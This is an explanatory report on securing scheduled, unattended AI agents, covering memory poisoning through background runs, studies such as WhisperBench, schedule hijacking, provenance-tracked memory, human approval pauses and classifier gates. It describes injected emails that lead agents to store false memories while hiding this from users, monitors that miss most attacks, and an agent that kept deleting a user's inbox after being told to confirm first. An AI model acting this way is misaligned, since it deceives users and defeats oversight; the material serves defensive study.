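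A run can instead share a conversation with its user. The agent then reads Monday's tickets in the same conversation where the manager asks her own questions. The chat window may never show her the tickets, but their text stays in the model's context, and the model can use it to answer her.

Many agents start each run with a new conversation but load a memory, such as a text file that earlier runs could edit. If the agent wrote "refunds: 90 days" in that file on Monday, it can repeat the claim on Thursday. The note may not mention the ticket, so the manager could easily take it for company policy.

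Notes can also come from a shared conversation. If the manager asks the agent on Monday afternoon to save whatever was important that day, it may save the refund claim, which she never saw, along with her own instructions.

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents that people reach through messaging apps, long used a shared conversation for its heartbeat. The heartbeat is a periodic background run in which the agent checks for anything that needs attention. Hermes Agent, a similar framework, starts a new conversation for each scheduled job but keeps memory files between jobs. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes tools that let the company's coding agent work in a shared context by repeating a prompt within an existing session.

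### False posts in a background check

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, traced false statements from OpenClaw's heartbeat into later answers. They built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted posts that recommended software versions with known security flaws, promoted the riskier of two fictional financial services, or cited research papers that don't exist. The posts contained ordinary misinformation but no commands for the agent, so a filter that looks for injected instructions would have had nothing to detect.

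The researchers gave five agents different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the first test, an agent read a post during a heartbeat and then answered a related question in the same conversation. The "bold" agent gave a misleading answer 61% of the time, the highest rate of the five, while the "skeptical" agent did so 17% of the time. The average was 47%. These figures come from the most persuasive condition, in which the post appeared to come from a moderator and every comment agreed with it. The agents were misled much less often when a comment expressed doubt. Access to web search lowered the average only to 44%, partly because the agents didn't always use it.

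In the second test, the user also made a save request and then asked the question in a new conversation. The third test did the same, but the agent browsed 20 posts, only one of which was false. The table shows how often the agents saved the false claim and how often it later misled them, without web search.

| User's request to save | Saved, single post | Misled later, single post | Saved, one post in 20 | Misled later, one post in 20 |
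|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Instruction that names the memory file | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The study's main rates, 91% for saving and 76% for later influence, depend on a single post and an unusually explicit save request. With web search, the rate of later influence fell to 42%. Each rate appears to rest on only 45 runs, one for each combination of five agents and nine cases, and a language model judged the answers.

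In these tests, the background run alone did not create a lasting memory. As the zeros in the first row show, no agent saved a false claim unless the user asked it to save something, though the request didn't have to mention the false post. OpenClaw can also save notes without a request, because in some configurations a model decides what to keep before the software condenses a long conversation.

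Zhang and colleagues tested the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026, so their percentages may not apply to later versions. In February, a developer proposed removing heartbeat turns from the conversation's record when they had nothing to report. The researchers argue that this leaves the shared context in place. As of October, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* still listed the main conversation as the default and a separate one as an option, described mainly as a way to cut costs. By late November, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, ordinary scheduled jobs had replaced the heartbeat, but the default job still ran every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation.

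The March study also doesn't show how much the background run contributed, because the agents never read the same posts at a user's request. They might have treated the posts as true just as often with someone watching.

### Does it matter that nobody is watching?

Many of the same researchers made that comparison in July in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They introduced WhisperBench, a set of 108 cases in which an attacker sends one email to an agent's inbox, and set aside 56 cases for the final test. Unlike the posts in the March study, these emails tried to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions. The attacker got no feedback or second attempt.

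An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false memory without revealing this in its visible reply, and the memory later affected an answer in a new conversation. In background runs, 87.5% of attacks succeeded against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and 71.4% succeeded against an agent that the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and Sonnet 4.6.

In the foreground version, a user asked the agent to check the inbox and summarise it. Each cell below gives the background rate first and the foreground rate second.

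| Model | Stored the false memory | Memory affected a later answer | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% / 94.6% | 87.5% / 87.5% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% / 51.8% | 71.4% / 48.2% | 71.4% / 48.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% / 92.9% | 82.1% / 89.3% | 80.4% / 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% / 98.2% | 82.1% / 85.7% | 78.6% / 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% / 89.3% | 91.1% / 80.4% | 91.1% / 76.8% |
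| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% / 96.4% | 85.7% / 85.7% | 75.0% / 42.9% |

The attack's end-to-end success rate was higher in the background for all six models, by 25 percentage points on average. Most of that gap comes from whether the reply revealed the attack, so it doesn't show that unattended agents are much easier to compromise. The average gap in how often the false memory affected a later answer was only four points. Without Sonnet 4.6, that average was 85.7% in both modes.

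For most of these models, running unattended made the compromise harder to notice but not more likely. This supports the claim that compromises take longer to detect in unattended runs, but gives little support to the idea that a model obeys strangers more readily when no user is present. The exception is Sonnet 4.6, which stored the false memory in 41 of 56 background cases and only 29 foreground cases.

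The two modes differ in more than whether a user is waiting. A request for a summary calls for a longer reply than a routine check, which gives the agent more chances to mention what it did. MiniMax-M2.5 also tended to print its private reasoning in its replies, which exposed attacks by accident and explains part of its large gap. The benchmark counts an attack as revealed if the reply contains the information, whether or not a real user would have read it and corrected the memory.

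In a further test, the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and what actions it had taken. The attack's end-to-end success rate against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, but the agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory affected a later answer in 48.2%. The report gave the user a chance to correct the memory but did not correct it automatically.

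These rates are probably higher than an average attacker would achieve. The researchers began with 200 candidate cases and kept only the 108 in which a false memory, inserted directly, changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, so they excluded memories that the agent would have ignored. They also assumed that the email had passed any spam filter. The models tested are older than Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted most of the attacks in the tests described earlier, though those tests measured immediate harm, not false memories.

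### Agents that can edit schedules

A hijacked agent that can create scheduled jobs can also carry the compromise forward by creating one. The new job starts automatically with the instructions the hijacked run gave it, whereas a false note may go unused until the agent finds it relevant. Because those instructions are the job's saved prompt, the model may give them more authority than a stranger's email. The job will still run even if the owner finds and deletes the false note.

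A hijacked ticket agent that can edit existing jobs could also make itself run more often, post its results to a different channel or switch off another job that checks its work. This risk is inferred from the agent's permissions, as neither of the two studies measured attacks of this kind.

Personal agents ordinarily have this permission because people want to be able to say "remind me every Friday". In October, OpenClaw's default heartbeat prompt directed the agent to use its scheduling tool for recurring tasks, so an unattended run could be expected to edit schedules. OpenClaw also lets administrators, and message senders whom the owner has listed, ask the agent to change or remove any job, whoever created it. OpenClaw's *managing jobs* describes a log of each administrator's request, which would help an investigator afterwards but doesn't prevent a bad change.

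According to the November documentation, a running job can edit its own "scratch" without gaining access to other jobs. Scratch is a private note that OpenClaw includes each time the job runs. This separation between jobs limits how far a compromise can spread through the schedule, but a hijacked run can still leave a false statement in scratch for the job's next run.

### Controls on memory and schedules

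A separate context for background runs would block the route in the March study because the false post would never enter the user's conversation. The post therefore couldn't affect the agent's next answer to her or be saved in the notes when she asked the agent to save its work. However, if the agent reports at 3 a.m. that a share price has crossed a threshold and the user replies "buy", an agent with a separate context may lack the information to interpret her reply. OpenClaw has an intermediate option, which runs a job separately but gives it a limited extract of the conversation from when the user created the job.

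Separate contexts protect much less if background runs can still write to a shared memory. Hermes starts each scheduled job in a new conversation, yet 82.1% of the WhisperBench attacks succeeded against it in the background, close to OpenClaw's 87.5%. It is safer to let background runs read the notes but not change them. This restriction would have little effect on the ticket agent, because the company can use an ordinary database column to record which tickets the agent has processed, but it would defeat much of the purpose of a personal assistant that is supposed to learn from incoming email.

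Another remedy is to record where each memory came from. *Ground Truth First* (2026) tested a memory that stores what other people say as attributed claims rather than facts. In the refund example, the note would read "a customer's ticket states that refunds last 90 days", and the manager would know to check. In 42 trials, the agent never asserted a planted claim as true. This is encouraging but limited evidence because the trials used only 14 different questions, and even 42 independent trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

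The source has to count for more than the wording. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that a system which judges trust from content alone gives high marks to a false statement that sounds confident. It proposes

trust = min(source trust, content trust)

so a stranger's claim can never score higher than the stranger, however well written it is. The low score also has to follow the claim when a trusted agent summarises it. Otherwise the summary would turn a customer's claim into the agent's own knowledge.

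Recorded sources can also restrict what the agent does with a memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a store that fixes each entry's origin when it is written. An untrusted entry can't supply a value for a consequential action, such as the address for an outgoing email, unless a separate step raises its status. In the developers' own tests across eight models, this design blocked all 1,152 attempts from four published attacks, while unprotected agents followed 38.2% of them. The agents completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks both with and without the design. *MemLineage* (2026) similarly blocks sensitive actions whose justification can be traced back to untrusted memories, but still lets the agent recall those memories.

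Such rules protect the agent's actions better than its answers. If the agent tells the manager that customers have 90 days to request a refund, it has taken no sensitive action, but she may act on the answer. The ticket agent also gets almost everything it needs to know about customers from the customers themselves, so a rule that ignores all untrusted sources would leave it with little to work with.

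Reviewing memory writes would let someone catch a false note before many runs have used it. The list of changes should come from the software that stores the notes, since a hijacked agent may omit changes from its own report. If the ticket agent writes two or three notes a day, a person can read them all in a minute. A busy personal assistant may write far more, and an automatic reviewer can miss many attacks. In the July study, a monitor that examined the full record of each run missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the Claude Code SDK agent. Rejecting every write is the surest method, and *MemPoison* (2026) includes it as a baseline to measure how much less useful it makes the agent.

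Expiry dates limit how long an undetected false note can do harm. Waiting alone doesn't help much, since in the tests of the store that fixes origins, attacks on unprotected agents still worked 51% to 61% of the time after up to eight other sessions. If every false note in the earlier calculation expired after a week, the average number of bad runs in a month would fall from 526 to about 369, or to about 80 if the notes expired after a day. The expiry date has to stay with the original claim, because a run that copies an old note into a new one would otherwise renew it. Short expiry also deletes useful memories, so it suits a list of current incidents better than a customer's lasting preferences.

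Recording the source of each memory also makes it easier to clean up once an owner discovers a false one. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways to repair a poisoned memory, and deleting every entry from an untrusted source worked best, with a recovery score of 0.64. Searching for suspicious content scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing, because a plausible false statement doesn't look suspicious. When a false statement was part of an otherwise legitimate entry from a trusted source, no automatic method could remove it without also destroying the legitimate part. The paper's tool sets such entries aside for a person to sort out.

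If the agent could edit schedules as well as notes, the owner should pause all jobs and check for new or changed ones before cleaning the notes, since a remaining job could write the false note again. In OpenClaw, archiving a conversation disables the jobs attached to it, and restoring the conversation doesn't switch them back on.

Withholding the scheduling tool is simpler. The ticket agent doesn't need to change when it runs, so the company loses nothing by removing this permission. A personal assistant needs the tool for reminders, but it could have it only when its user is asking for one, not during a background check of her email. This works best if the background checks and the user's requests have separate contexts. In a shared conversation, text from the 3 a.m. check would still be in the model's context when the user asks for a reminder at nine and the tool becomes available.

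## Approval by a person: when it can be asked and what it catches

None of the automatic checks caught the stranger's false address for customer 4182, but a support manager could have discovered the fraud by phoning the customer. The main reason to ask a person before an agent acts is that people can use information that no program in the run has. However, the run has to wait for an answer, and the person may approve the request without examining it.

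### Five moments to ask

The fictional company could ask its support manager about the ticket agent's work at five moments.

| When she is asked | What she can see | What limits her decision |
|---|---|---|
| When someone configures the task | The saved prompt, tools, access, schedule and destinations | The tickets don't exist yet |
| When a run starts | What triggered it, any text that came with the trigger, and the tickets already waiting | The agent hasn't read or decided anything yet |
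| Before an action | The proposed change and, if the software shows them, the steps that led to it | She can't see what the run will do next |
| Before the release of a held result | The finished summary or the whole batch of changes | Actions that the software didn't hold have already taken effect |
| After the effect | The log, the changed rows and any complaints | She can only repair the damage |

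Approval at the start of a run can't cover content the agent has not yet read. Anthropic follows the same logic in not counting a saved prompt as consent for actions during the run. The manager could read every waiting ticket before approving the 3 a.m. run, but then she would have done much of the agent's work, and another ticket might arrive in the meantime. Run approval is more useful against runs that should not happen at all, such as those someone starts with a leaked token.

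Some products ask for approval at more than one of these moments. Team Assistant's *One conversation became an automation* describes scheduled agents whose owner approves the schedule together with a list of tools the agent may use without asking. If the agent needs any other tool, the run pauses and the owner can approve or deny the request from a notification. A summary follows when the run ends.

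But the owner approves whole tools in advance, not each use of them. In the vendor's example, a sales lead approves one tool that reads the company's sales data, one that reads her Gmail and one that sends email. Together they give the run private data, outside text and an outgoing channel, the three parts of Willison's leak test. A stranger could use an email to try to make the agent send out sales figures through a tool she has already approved.

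An approval request just before an action is more specific, but the action alone may not show what is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The user would have to know how the agent made the file several steps earlier to notice the problem.

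Reviewing a whole batch of requests can reveal patterns that aren't visible in a single request, such as 30 new addresses on Harbour Road in one night.

### How a run pauses and resumes

An agent told to ask before acting may not comply. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A reliable pause requires software outside the model to hold the tool call. Wang (2026), in *The Human Gate*, describes a commercial gateway for MCP tools that can hold a matching call, create an approval request and notify an approver.

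A complete pause has six steps:

1. Save the run's state, including what the agent has read and what it proposes to do.
2. Notify someone who has the authority and the knowledge to decide.
3. Bind the decision to the exact action and its arguments.
4. Set a time when the request expires.
5. After approval, recheck the data that the request relied on.
6. Carry out the action once.

Saving the state also means recording that the run is waiting. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, point out that ordinary schedulers treat blocked work as idle, although an agent with a pending approval is still partway through its task. If the 02:00 ticket run is waiting and nothing marks its ticket as taken, the runs from 03:00 to 08:00 may all find the same ticket and ask the same question, leaving the manager with seven identical requests at 09:00. Team Assistant skips a run if the previous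 one is still in progress. If it counts a waiting run as in progress, it would skip the next six runs because of a single question at 02:00. Marking only the affected ticket as "awaiting approval" would avoid both problems.

The notification has to reach someone who can answer the approval request. In Anthropic's cloud tasks, the request waits in the run's session, which the owner opens from the task's page. Teammates don't share these tasks, so a colleague presumably can't answer while the owner is on holiday.

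Binding the approval to a specific action prevents the agent from getting approval for one action and carrying out another. Hossain and colleagues recommend that the approval prompt show the tool, file and recipient as a separate monitor recorded them, not as the agent describes them. If the arguments change after the review, the software should check again. A file name is not specific enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run setup.py. Approving it permits whatever code the script contains, and the agent might still edit the script before running it. To prevent an edited script from running, the software can store a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and refuse to continue if the hash no longer matches.

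The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server stop and ask for confirmation. According to MCP's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the server ends the call and returns a list of what it needs, with a token that holds its state. The client collects the answer and sends it back with the token. MCP requires servers to treat the returned token as if an attacker could have altered it, and to verify it if it affects what the call may do. It also recommends tying the token to the authenticated user and giving it a short expiry. A short expiry suits a user at a screen, but if a scheduled run asks at 02:00 and someone answers at 09:00, the token will probably have expired and the server will have to ask again.

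Resuming a run after a person answers can also repeat work. The client sends the original call a second time, which TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* sums up as "The resume is a retry". *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), explains that the tool's code then runs again with the answers supplied. If the code adds a $20 credit before asking for confirmation, it could add another $20 the second time. TinyFish also reports guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency. The tool's developer therefore has to put the question before any change or use an idempotency key.

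### A 02:00 request answered at 09:00

At 02:00 the ticket agent reads a genuine request from customer 5310, who is moving from Mill Lane to Harbour Road. The run requests approval and waits. At 07:30 the customer phones to say that the move has fallen through and she is going to Station Street instead, and a colleague enters that address. At 09:00 the manager opens the overnight approval request, which still shows a change from Mill Lane to Harbour Road. It matches the ticket, so she approves it. If the software then carries out the stored action, it replaces the correct address with an outdated one. The agent made no mistake and the manager read the request carefully, but the data had changed while the run was waiting.

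A version number can catch this. The database raises the number whenever someone changes the record, and the request stores the number from 02:00, say 17. The approved write then has a condition:

change the address only if customer = 5310 and version = 17

The colleague's update has raised the version to 18, so the database changes nothing. The software should report this as a lapsed approval and prepare a new request with the current address. It has to look for this outcome explicitly, since the write may raise no error. The version check and the write have to be a single database operation, or a colleague could change the record between them.

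The version number covers only the customer's record, so the recheck should include the ticket too. If the customer had withdrawn her request in a second ticket at 08:00 instead of phoning, the record would still be at version 17 and the outdated address would be entered. However, if the version rises each time a customer logs in, many overnight approvals will lapse needlessly, so the company may prefer to compare only the address and the ticket's status.

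The software could also refresh the request when the manager opens it. She would then see Station Street as the current address and probably ask why the agent wants to change it. The condition on the write is still necessary, because the record can change again while she reads.

### When nobody answers

If the request expires unanswered, the software can refuse the action or proceed with it. Refusing is the usual choice for security. Sharma and Shah want a policy that denies ambiguous actions by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related rule for runs that have no screen for asking the user. The software normally asks the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, but in these runs it ends the process.

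Refusal can also do harm. If a customer really has moved and her new address is still waiting when the warehouse prints labels at 6 a.m., her parcel goes to the old one. Let q be the share of unanswered requests that are harmful, H the cost of carrying out a harmful one, and D the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Proceeding is cheaper on average only if

q < D / (D + H)

If a stolen parcel costs the company $150 and refusing a legitimate address change costs it $15 for a misdirected parcel, the threshold is about 9%. Proceeding with address changes could then make sense if fraud is rare. If a deletion would cost $100,000 to repair and refusing it would still cost $15, the threshold falls to 0.015%.

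These thresholds assume that q stays the same whatever the company does. An attacker who learns that requests go through when nobody answers will file tickets at night, which raises q for requests made then. Proceeding on timeout also turns approval into a delay during which someone may object. That may be acceptable for a mark such as "likely to cancel", which is easy to reverse, but not for a deletion or a message to outsiders.

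Refusing a request may not stop the agent either, because it can try another way to reach the same goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that this is often welcome, for instance when an agent finishes a task without the sensitive file it first asked for. It can feel like overreach if the person objected to the purpose, not just the method. If the manager refuses an address change because she suspects fraud, the software should block every change to that customer's record until she has investigated.

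### What the MCP specification recommends

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason. *Tools* also recommends that applications ask for confirmation and show users a tool's inputs before calling it, but the protocol does not require any particular way of involving the user.

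An unattended run with no action approval therefore departs from the recommendation without breaking the protocol. It is debatable whether a sleeping owner counts as a person able to deny a call. She can turn the task off in principle, but she won't do so between 3:00 and 3:01. Connecting a tool through MCP also doesn't necessarily add an approval step, so the company has to check whether its own MCP client adds one.

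The new pause doesn't guarantee that a person decides. The client software can respond to a server's requests automatically once a developer has registered code to handle them. If that code always confirms, the server would receive confirmation without anyone seeing the request.

### High approval rates and wrong approvals

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly every request. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that they accepted 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97% in August. Most requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so these figures don't show how often users approve dangerous ones. If five requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of all requests, and a reviewer who never reads anything approves 100%. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses 30, which could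 include all five dangerous requests or none.

Other usage data are a better measure of how much attention people pay. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do examine some questions closely. But 62% have bypassed permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% by their 750th session.

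Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets this rise as growing trust, but adds that some users may just be changing a default they never wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Interruptions can replace approvals only while someone is watching the session, so they are not an option for an unattended run at 3 a.m.

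Measuring errors requires an experiment in which the researchers know which requests people should refuse. Three experiments from 2026 did this.

| Experiment and approval method | People | Requests to refuse that people approved | Legitimate requests that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding session | 1,053 | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Yan, a question before each action | 34 | 40.3% | 94.1% |
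| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt that states the consequence | 20 | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Anthropic had a research company replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with a classifier. Even so, with so few refusals, it is hard to rely on someone who approves commands all day.

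Yan's participants had no professional software background and supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because the session was short, the descriptions were in plain language and unauthorised actions were common. The test also counted some fairly innocent actions as overreach, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. Excluding that action, participants approved about 32% of the overreach.

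Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Yan had another 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then faced 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because participants got no prompts about actions they had set to "never", and Yan recruited some of this group later. The preference for "ask" is also a problem for unattended runs, because it postpones the decision until the run, when nobody is there to make it.

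The content of the prompt probably matters more. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests, and divided them among four kinds of prompt. With a short description of the action, volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact arguments lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log lowered it to 32.5%. The fourth prompt gave the same facts as the log and stated their combined effect, for instance that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Volunteers approved the fewest unsafe requests with this prompt, 24.2%, but the difference from the log could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of these two prompts.

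Better prompts take longer to read and may lead people to refuse more legitimate work. Suppose that 10 of the ticket agent's next 1,000 requests are harmful and the manager decides like the volunteers. With the short description, she would approve five or six harmful requests and refuse 82 legitimate ones. With the prompt that states the consequence, she would approve two or three harmful requests and refuse 141 legitimate ones. At the median decision times of 16.3 and 33.2 seconds, her review time would grow from about 4.5 hours to a little over nine. These are rough estimates, and the volunteers saw far more unsafe requests than she would. With so few harmful requests, she may become less watchful and approve more requests, both harmful and legitimate.

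### When a question is worth asking

People who favour approval see it as the last check before an irreversible action. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though it has made its classifier the default. It also conceded in its earlier post that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. At Anthropic's measured rate, a person would stop about one dangerous command in seven, but even a weak check can be worthwhile when a single refusal might save a database.

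Critics answer that people come to approve requests out of habit, so approval adds delay and little protection. Frequent requests can even leave people less protected than before if they push them to turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. Seeing the plan doesn't always help either, as the DataTalks.Club deletion showed.

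The critics are right about routine changes. At 16.3 seconds each, the ticket agent's maximum of 1,200 changes a day would take the manager almost five and a half hours to review, and she would soon be in the same position as the testers who had seen more than 50 prompts. Most of these changes put an easily reversed mark on an account, so the company would do better with automatic checks and a way to undo mistakes.

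Address changes and credits are a better use of her time. If there are 15 a day, she can read a detailed prompt for each in about eight minutes total. The prompt should include the old and new values, the ticket and how its sender proved who they were. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests telling people whether they could recover from the action, which would help her decide where to take more care. If five of the 15 senders haven't proved who they are, she can phone those customers, including customer 4182, on the number already on file. At five minutes a call, the whole job takes about half an hour a day.

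## Rules, classifiers and data-flow checks that decide without a person

If the support manager reviews 15 address changes and credits a day, up to 1,185 of the ticket agent's daily changes still need an automatic check that works at any hour. Software can decide in three ways. A fixed rule compares an action with limits that someone wrote in advance. A classifier estimates whether the action is acceptable. A data-flow check allows or blocks an action according to where its information came from.

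### Fixed rules

Glean's *Security Best Practices for Scheduled Triggers Agents*, documentation for a workplace search and agent product, describes a list of write tools that agents may use in the background without confirmation. Only an administrator can add tools to it. Other write tools still require a user's confirmation or are unavailable to background runs. A company can also stop ordinary members from publishing agents, so that a moderator must review each agent first.

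Glean's software enforces the tool list, but other limits are only guidance for whoever builds the agent, so an agent may run without them. Glean advises builders to enter exact destinations, such as the ID of one Slack channel, rather than let the agent work out a destination such as everyone in an email thread. An outsider who joined that thread would become a recipient. Glean also recommends capping the number of items each run may change.

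PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, applies a policy that removes forbidden tools from an agent before a scheduled run starts. The agent then can't call those tools, no matter what it reads. By default, the policy removes only the tools for creating scheduled jobs and for interactive messaging, so an agent that had a tool for deleting data would keep it.

A developer can extend this deny list or write an allow list instead. An allow list keeps any tool added later unavailable until someone approves it, while a deny list lets the new tool work immediately. PraisonAI warns that a developer's own deny list replaces the default one. Someone who writes one to ban shell commands could unintentionally restore the agent's ability to schedule itself.

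The same policy scans the starting prompt for six wording patterns common in prompt injections. PraisonAI exempts the developer's own instructions, because a sentence telling the agent to keep its instructions secret would match a pattern and block every scheduled run. The scan happens once, before the model starts work, so it would miss tickets that the agent fetches later with a tool.

### A policy for the ticket agent

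The fictional company could give its ticket agent this policy:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tools | Read tickets and customer records, change the "likely to cancel" mark, request an address change or credit, and post a summary. Deny everything else. |
| Arguments | Each write must name a ticket, and the customer number must match the account on that ticket. The mark must be yes or no, and a credit must be $20. |
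| Destinations | Post only to one chat channel, identified by its ID. Serve only fixed fields to MCP clients. |
| Volumes | Change at most 50 rows and post one message per run. Change at most 1,200 rows a day across all runs. |
| Exceptions | Address changes and credits wait for the support manager. |
| Failures | If the software can't evaluate a rule, it denies the action. |

As with approval pauses, a program outside the model has to enforce these rules.

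The daily limit would restrict someone with a leaked trigger token to 1,200 changes a day, compared with 36,000 under the per-run limit alone. However, at 30 runs an hour, the attacker could use up that allowance in 48 minutes, and the company's own runs couldn't change anything until the next day. The company could prevent this by reserving part of the allowance for scheduled runs.

Like the transaction test, the argument rule would catch most mix-ups between the two customers called Maria Lopez. It would still accept the stranger's address for customer 4182, because a rule that permits a write doesn't check whether the value is true. Under this policy, only the manager's review could stop the false address.

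Rules also block legitimate work that their author didn't foresee. A customer who writes from an unfamiliar email address may not match any account. If an outage produces 80 complaints from customers who want to leave, the agent can mark only 50 of them in that hour. The company can raise the limit, but a higher limit permits more damage on every other day.

### How Anthropic's auto mode decides

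Anthropic's cloud scheduled tasks normally run in auto mode, which combines rules with a classifier. According to Anthropic, each action goes through a fixed order of checks, with a few exceptions:

1. If the action matches an allow, ask or deny rule, that rule decides.
2. If the action only reads data or edits a file in the working folder, the software allows it.
3. The classifier judges everything else, including writes through connectors.
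4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach.

Because of this order, allow rules can let actions skip the classifier. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit any command, but still applies narrower ones. If an owner always allows updates through the database connector, the classifier won't review those updates.

An ask rule makes the agent in a scheduled run stop and wait for approval, even if the classifier would have allowed the action. An owner might use one for credits, where a delay does less harm than a mistake. Anthropic's system checks deny and ask rules before the classifier runs, so the classifier can't overrule them.

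After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, Anthropic shows a permission prompt in a cloud task and waits for an answer. Owners can't change these thresholds. Anthropic no longer ends command-line runs that have nowhere to show the prompt. According to its newer documentation, the agent keeps working while the blocked action stays blocked. A hijacked agent can therefore keep trying.

Since a recent version, command-line runs with no chosen permission mode deny every action that needs approval, unless a rule or the developer's own code allows it. The same saved task could therefore be subject to a classifier in Anthropic's cloud but to a strict allow list when the company starts it from its own cron job.

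The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier towards allowing a harmful action. It also withholds tool results so that text planted in them can't reach the classifier directly. The probes mentioned earlier scan those results and warn the agent.

Withholding tool results also limits what the classifier can catch. With the ticket agent, the classifier would see a request to change customer 4182's address but not the ticket behind it, so it couldn't detect that the agent had copied the address from the wrong ticket or invented it. Developers can attach a note to a tool's result for the classifier to read, such as the account number that the ticket system recorded. Including the ticket's text would again expose the classifier to text written by a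 stranger.

Auto mode's default rules mainly concern code and infrastructure. They block mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to the structure of live databases and the Terraform command that destroys infrastructure, but they list nothing like a single plausible change to a customer's address. The classifier might have stopped the command that deleted the DataTalks.Club platform, although the platform's owner had agreed to the plan and a user's specific approval can lift some blocks.

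### What the error rates mean for 10,000 actions

A false positive is a harmless action that the gate blocks, and a false negative is a harmful action that it allows. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from its employees' coding sessions. The false-negative rate was 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted, and 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

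These rates come from two stages. A quick filter flags anything that might be dangerous, and the classifier then reasons about the flagged actions and releases most of the harmless ones. Used alone, the filter allowed only 6.6% of the harmful actions in the set of 52, but it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones.

The table applies the rates for harmless actions and for the 52 real cases to 10,000 actions. The number of harmful actions is an assumption.

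| Harmful actions among 10,000 | Gate | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Both stages | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 50 | Both stages | 8.5 | 40 | 51% |
| 500 | Both stages | 85 | 38 | 92% |
| 50 | Quick filter alone | 3.3 | 846 | 5% |

At its maximum rate, the ticket agent would make 10,000 changes in a little over eight days. If 50 of them were harmful, the classifier would allow about one harmful change and block about five harmless ones each day. The quick filter alone would stop about five more harmful changes over the eight days but block roughly 800 more harmless ones.

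When harmful actions are rare, most of a classifier's blocks are mistakes even though its false-positive rate is low. An owner who finds five false alarms for every correct block in the log might conclude that the classifier is useless and add a broad allow rule, which would also let harmful actions through.

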